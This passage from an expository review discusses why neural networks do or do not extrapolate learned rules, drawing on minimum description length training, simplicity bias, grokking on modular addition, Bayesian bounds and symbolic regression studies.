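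The penalties on weight size are lower for the trained network because the perfect one uses weights of 127 to hold its memory gates fully open or shut. A squared penalty is 16,129 for a weight of 127 and 0.38 for a weight of 0.614. Lan and colleagues instead write each weight as a fraction and count the bits, so 127 takes 19 bits and 0.614, or 307/500, takes 39. They want to prevent a network from storing information uncounted in small but very precise weights, which a penalty on size does not do.

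They evaluated only 2,601 weight settings around each network, on a grid along two random directions, so a better or worse solution could lie elsewhere. But for a simpler recurrent network, El-Naggar and colleagues had already shown mathematically in 2023 that exact counting does not minimize the usual losses.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started gradient descent at perfect networks to see whether it would stay there. It drifted away on all three languages they could test in this way. For strings of balanced parentheses, the description of the weights grew from 148 bits to about 4,900 in 1,000 passes through the data. This exaggerates how far the weights moved, because changing a weight from 1 to 0.998 already increases its length from 7 bits to 39. The loss on test strings is more informative. Without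 a penalty, it rose only from 0.8 to 1.0 per cent above the theoretical minimum. With a penalty on absolute or squared weights, which is supposed to help generalisation, it ended 5.0 or 4.4 per cent above, respectively.

### Short descriptions of a finite sample

The shortest description of a finite sample can also be a wrong rule. Another of Abudy and colleagues' tasks uses two kinds of brackets, which have to match, as in [()]. Their hand-built network does this perfectly and takes 579 bits. A search that minimised description length replaced it with a network of 327 bits, whose loss on test strings was 2 per cent above the minimum. The shorter network needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training data, so its total description was much shorter. Because only the encoding of the data gets longer as the sample grows, the perfect network would have had the shorter total with about 29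 times as much data.

More data can't always identify the right program. Papazov and colleagues cite a theorem that Gold proved in 1967. Suppose a learner sees more and more input–output pairs of an unknown function and revises its guess after each one. No algorithm eventually settles on the right program for every computable function. This limit applies even to a learner that could search through all programs for the shortest. It does not apply when the candidates are restricted to a list of formulas that each give an answer for every input. Picking the first formula that fits the data then eventually leads to the right one, provided it is on the list. A scientist who considers only formulas built from a few operations is in this position. The data still have to distinguish the law from the other formulas on the list, which can be impossible in practice when different processes produce the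 same observations over the range the training data cover.

### Searching for the short solution

Gradient descent cannot minimise description length directly, because the number of bits needed to write a weight as a fraction changes in jumps, leaving no slope to follow. Abudy and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many networks and keeps those that score better. It ran on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours per experiment, while their gradient descent runs took less than an hour on a personal computer. They also put the perfect network into the starting population, so their results show that the search keeps a good solution under this objective, but not that it can find one.

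Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) reported in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* that such training does find good solutions. Their small networks learned to add and to handle several languages that require counting, often with 100 per cent accuracy. The networks were small enough to understand, so the researchers could prove them correct for inputs of any length. But Abudy and colleagues report that the same method failed on the two kinds of brackets, and they attribute the failure to the search.

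The clearest failures of gradient descent as a search come from the arithmetic units. The training data in Madsen and Johansen's tests had no noise, so a unit that can divide would have zero error with weights of exactly 1 and −1. None of 100 runs found these weights, although no others could have had a lower squared error. Training also missed the best available solution in networks that can't express the law. All 24 ReLU networks that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² had larger errors than the best network with the same number of segments.

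But searching for short formulas directly is hard too. Rocha and colleagues point out that finding the best formula is NP-hard, and that programs built to do this still miss a substantial share of the known equations in benchmark tests. So the failures of gradient descent are not evidence that another practical method would succeed.

Gradient descent has also found a general rule in a harder case than addition. Papazov and colleagues trained a controller with 4,335 parameters to act as a universal interpreter, a program that reads another program and runs it. They trained it on 75 recordings of a hand-written interpreter running five programs on inputs of at most five symbols. The trained controller then worked on inputs of up to 500 symbols, the longest tested, and on five programs it had never seen. The researchers extracted a finite machine from the controller and proved that it was equivalent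 to the hand-written interpreter. The conditions were favourable, because the recordings showed every move and the controller could loop and use unlimited external memory, which put a short rule within reach.

### Evidence for a bias towards simple functions

Some researchers argue that neural networks favour short descriptions even when they aren't explicitly trained to. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew billions of random weight settings for a small network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions from these inputs to a yes-or-no answer, so if all were equally likely, practically none would have turned up twice. Instead, simple functions turned up repeatedly, and a function's frequency fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, measured by how far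 a compression program could shorten its table of answers. If training picks more or less at random among the networks that fit the data, it will usually pick a simple one.

This bias is compatible with the failure on x². How simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. In the language of ReLU networks, a straight line is simple and every bend adds to the length. Past the last training point, a network with the smallest weights continues in a straight line because another bend would require larger weights. Failures to extrapolate thus do not show that networks lack a preference for simplicity, because they also occur when a network prefers simple functions by a measure that ranks x² as complicated.

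Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, is the best-known case of a network learning a general rule. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fitted these pairs early, but answered the remaining pairs correctly only after thousands of further training steps. Nanda and colleagues then worked out its method. It represents each number as an angle, and adds the angles:

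- 100 becomes 100/113 of a full turn, or 318.6 degrees.
- 20 becomes 63.7 degrees.
- The sum, 382.3 degrees, is the same angle as 22.3 degrees, which belongs to 7.

The network uses several such circles at once, each with the numbers spaced differently. A table of all the answers would take about 87,000 bits, while the rule takes a few lines of code. The network needed weight decay to learn the rule, so in this case a penalty on large weights favored the shorter description. In the LSTM of Lan and colleagues, a penalty on large weights had the opposite effect, because exact counting needed large weights.

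The modular network's success is not extrapolation, however. The held-out pairs came from the same set as the training pairs, and every number from 0 to 112 had occurred in training. The network has no input code for 113, so it cannot be tested on that number.

Bayesian theory makes the connection between simplicity and extrapolation more precise. A Bayesian learner keeps every possible weight setting, weights each one by how well it has predicted so far, and averages their predictions. Let p be the share of weight settings, before training, that compute the true law. The average then gives the observed answers at least p times the probability that the true law gives them. Over any sequence of questions, the learner's total extra loss compared with the true law is therefore at most

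log₂(1/p) bits.

If one weight setting in 2¹⁰⁰ computes the law, the total is at most 100 bits, regardless of how many questions there are or where their inputs lie. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of program length, had earlier applied the same reasoning to programs, where a law with a short program has a large share. In 2025, Lucius Bushnaq derived a similar bound for Bayesian learning in neural networks, including for inputs outside the training distribution, and related it to program length.

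For x², the bound is infinite, because a ReLU network of fixed size can't compute x² for all numbers and p is therefore zero. The bound also assumes that the learner is told the right answer after each question. If the bound is 100 bits, the learner may use up all 100 on the first questions outside the training range, which are the ones that an extrapolation test contains. Gradient descent arrives at one weight setting rather than averaging over all of them, so the theorem applies to it only as far as the two methods behave alike. Abudy and colleagues are sceptical of claims that gradient descent has a built-in preference for good generalisation. They suggest that its successes may come from stopping before it has fully minimised the loss, since full minimisation would lead to overfitting.

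### Exactness at inference

Rocha and colleagues argue that a system generalises outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses for the new input is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data, meaning that its parts and operations correspond to those of the mechanism for every admissible input. This criterion does not mention length. For squaring, the formula x·x meets it, apart from rounding, but a chain of fitted segments does not, however small its error. Gradient descent may take part in finding the representation, because the criterion concerns only what the system uses to answer.

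Their strongest case is the experiment with sin(x² + y²), in which someone who knows the function's period can work out the answer at 56.3 per cent of the distant test points. The quantity u = x² + y² ran from 1 to 4.84 in training and from 4.84 to 16 in the test. Shifted by one period, the training interval covers u from 7.28 to 11.12, and shifted by two, it covers u from 13.57 to the end of the test range. These stretches make up 6.27 of the 11.16 units in the test range, or 56.2 per cent, which is close to the 56.3 per cent counted.

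A search through formulas built from x, y and a fixed set of operations recovered sin(x² + y²) exactly. It ranked candidates by n·log(mean squared error) + k·log n, for n training points and a formula with k adjustable numbers. This score is a description length, meaning the length of a message that gives the numbers and then the remaining errors. The recovered formula had an error of about 10⁻¹⁶ at the distant points whose values the training data determine. The next-best formula had a training error about 30 orders of magnitude larger, so the researchers could tell from the training data alone that the search had succeeded.

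Given the set of operations, 1,200 training points were enough to single out the law, so a lack of data doesn't explain why the networks failed on this function. A network with sine units had a training error 6 to more than 100 times smaller than a ReLU network's, but its errors at new distances were between 1.10 and 1.31. Always answering 0 would have been better, because the function never exceeds 1 in size. The distant points with determined answers were also further from the training data, on average, than the other distant points. A method that distrusts answers for faraway inputs would therefore have tended to reject the determined answers and keep the others.

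Exactness also helps when a system applies several steps in a row. If every step doubles the error it receives and adds up to 0.0001 of its own, the total error can reach about 105 after 20 steps. Exact steps add no error, so the result stays exact however many there are.

Rocha and colleagues say that the criterion is not a theorem, and claim only that it predicts successes and failures better than architecture, capacity or the amount of data does. If "generalises" means exact agreement at every distance, the criterion comes close to being true by definition, because a system that agrees with the mechanism everywhere for a reason one can state is hard to distinguish from one that is structurally equivalent to it. If "generalises" allows small errors, the criterion seems to be false, because the graph networks that Nerem and colleagues trained on small graphs stayed within 0.5 per cent of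 the true shortest paths on graphs with 1,000 nodes, although their weights were fitted and not exact.

The search also needed the right operation to be available. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine from the set of operations, the search returned a wrong formula without a warning, and that formula still beat its nearest rival by a wide margin. The only sign of the mistake was a training error four orders of magnitude above the noise level, which would be harder to notice with noisier data. People can at least inspect a list of operations, but the designer still had to include the sine.

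Rocha and colleagues name several findings that would refute their criterion. One is a fully differentiable system that relies on a fitted approximation yet agrees exactly with a law that is not piecewise linear, even on shifts an opponent chooses. Papazov and colleagues' controllers come close. Their internal states are continuous numbers fitted by gradient descent, and the best of them matched every step of adding 5,000-digit numbers. But at each step the controller turns its scores into one symbol and one move, and the proofs cover the finite machines extracted from the controllers. Rocha and colleagues could fairly count this as the discovery of an exact rule. However, they present the criterion as a way to predict failures from the architecture alone, and here one has to examine the trained network to learn whether it uses a fitted approximation or an exact rule.

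### Capturing a law only within the training support

A network that matches x² to within 0.01 between −5 and 5, using 50 straight segments, is closer to a table with a separate entry for each stretch of 0.2. It contains no squaring operation, and the table has no entry for an input of 6. People sometimes conclude from results like these that a network "captured the law, but only within the training support", which is an odd description when the law is x². A short program for x² works on any input, and limiting it to inputs between −5 and 5 makes it longer.

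The phrase makes better sense for the modular addition network, whose rule is general but limited by the set of input codes. The same is true of He and Wu's controller, which reversed strings of up to a million symbols once they gave it longer clocks. In both networks, the part that contains the rule is separate from the part that sets the range, so one can check the claim by replacing only the part that sets the range. This would not help the ReLU network, because it contains only the entries of its table.

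A second check is how much the network has to grow with the range. A ReLU network with one hidden layer needs twice as many segments to match x² over twice the range at the same accuracy, while the controllers for addition kept the same weights from 3 digits to 5,000. A network that has to grow in proportion to the range is approximating the law piece by piece, even if its errors are too small to notice.

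Neither check works if one looks only at the network's outputs within the training support. Janzing and Schölkopf suggest describing probabilities only up to some accuracy, because exact values may have no finite description. At an accuracy of 0.01, the 50 segments and x² are both correct descriptions of the data between −5 and 5. Saying that the network captured the law there can only mean that its outputs are within 0.01 of x².
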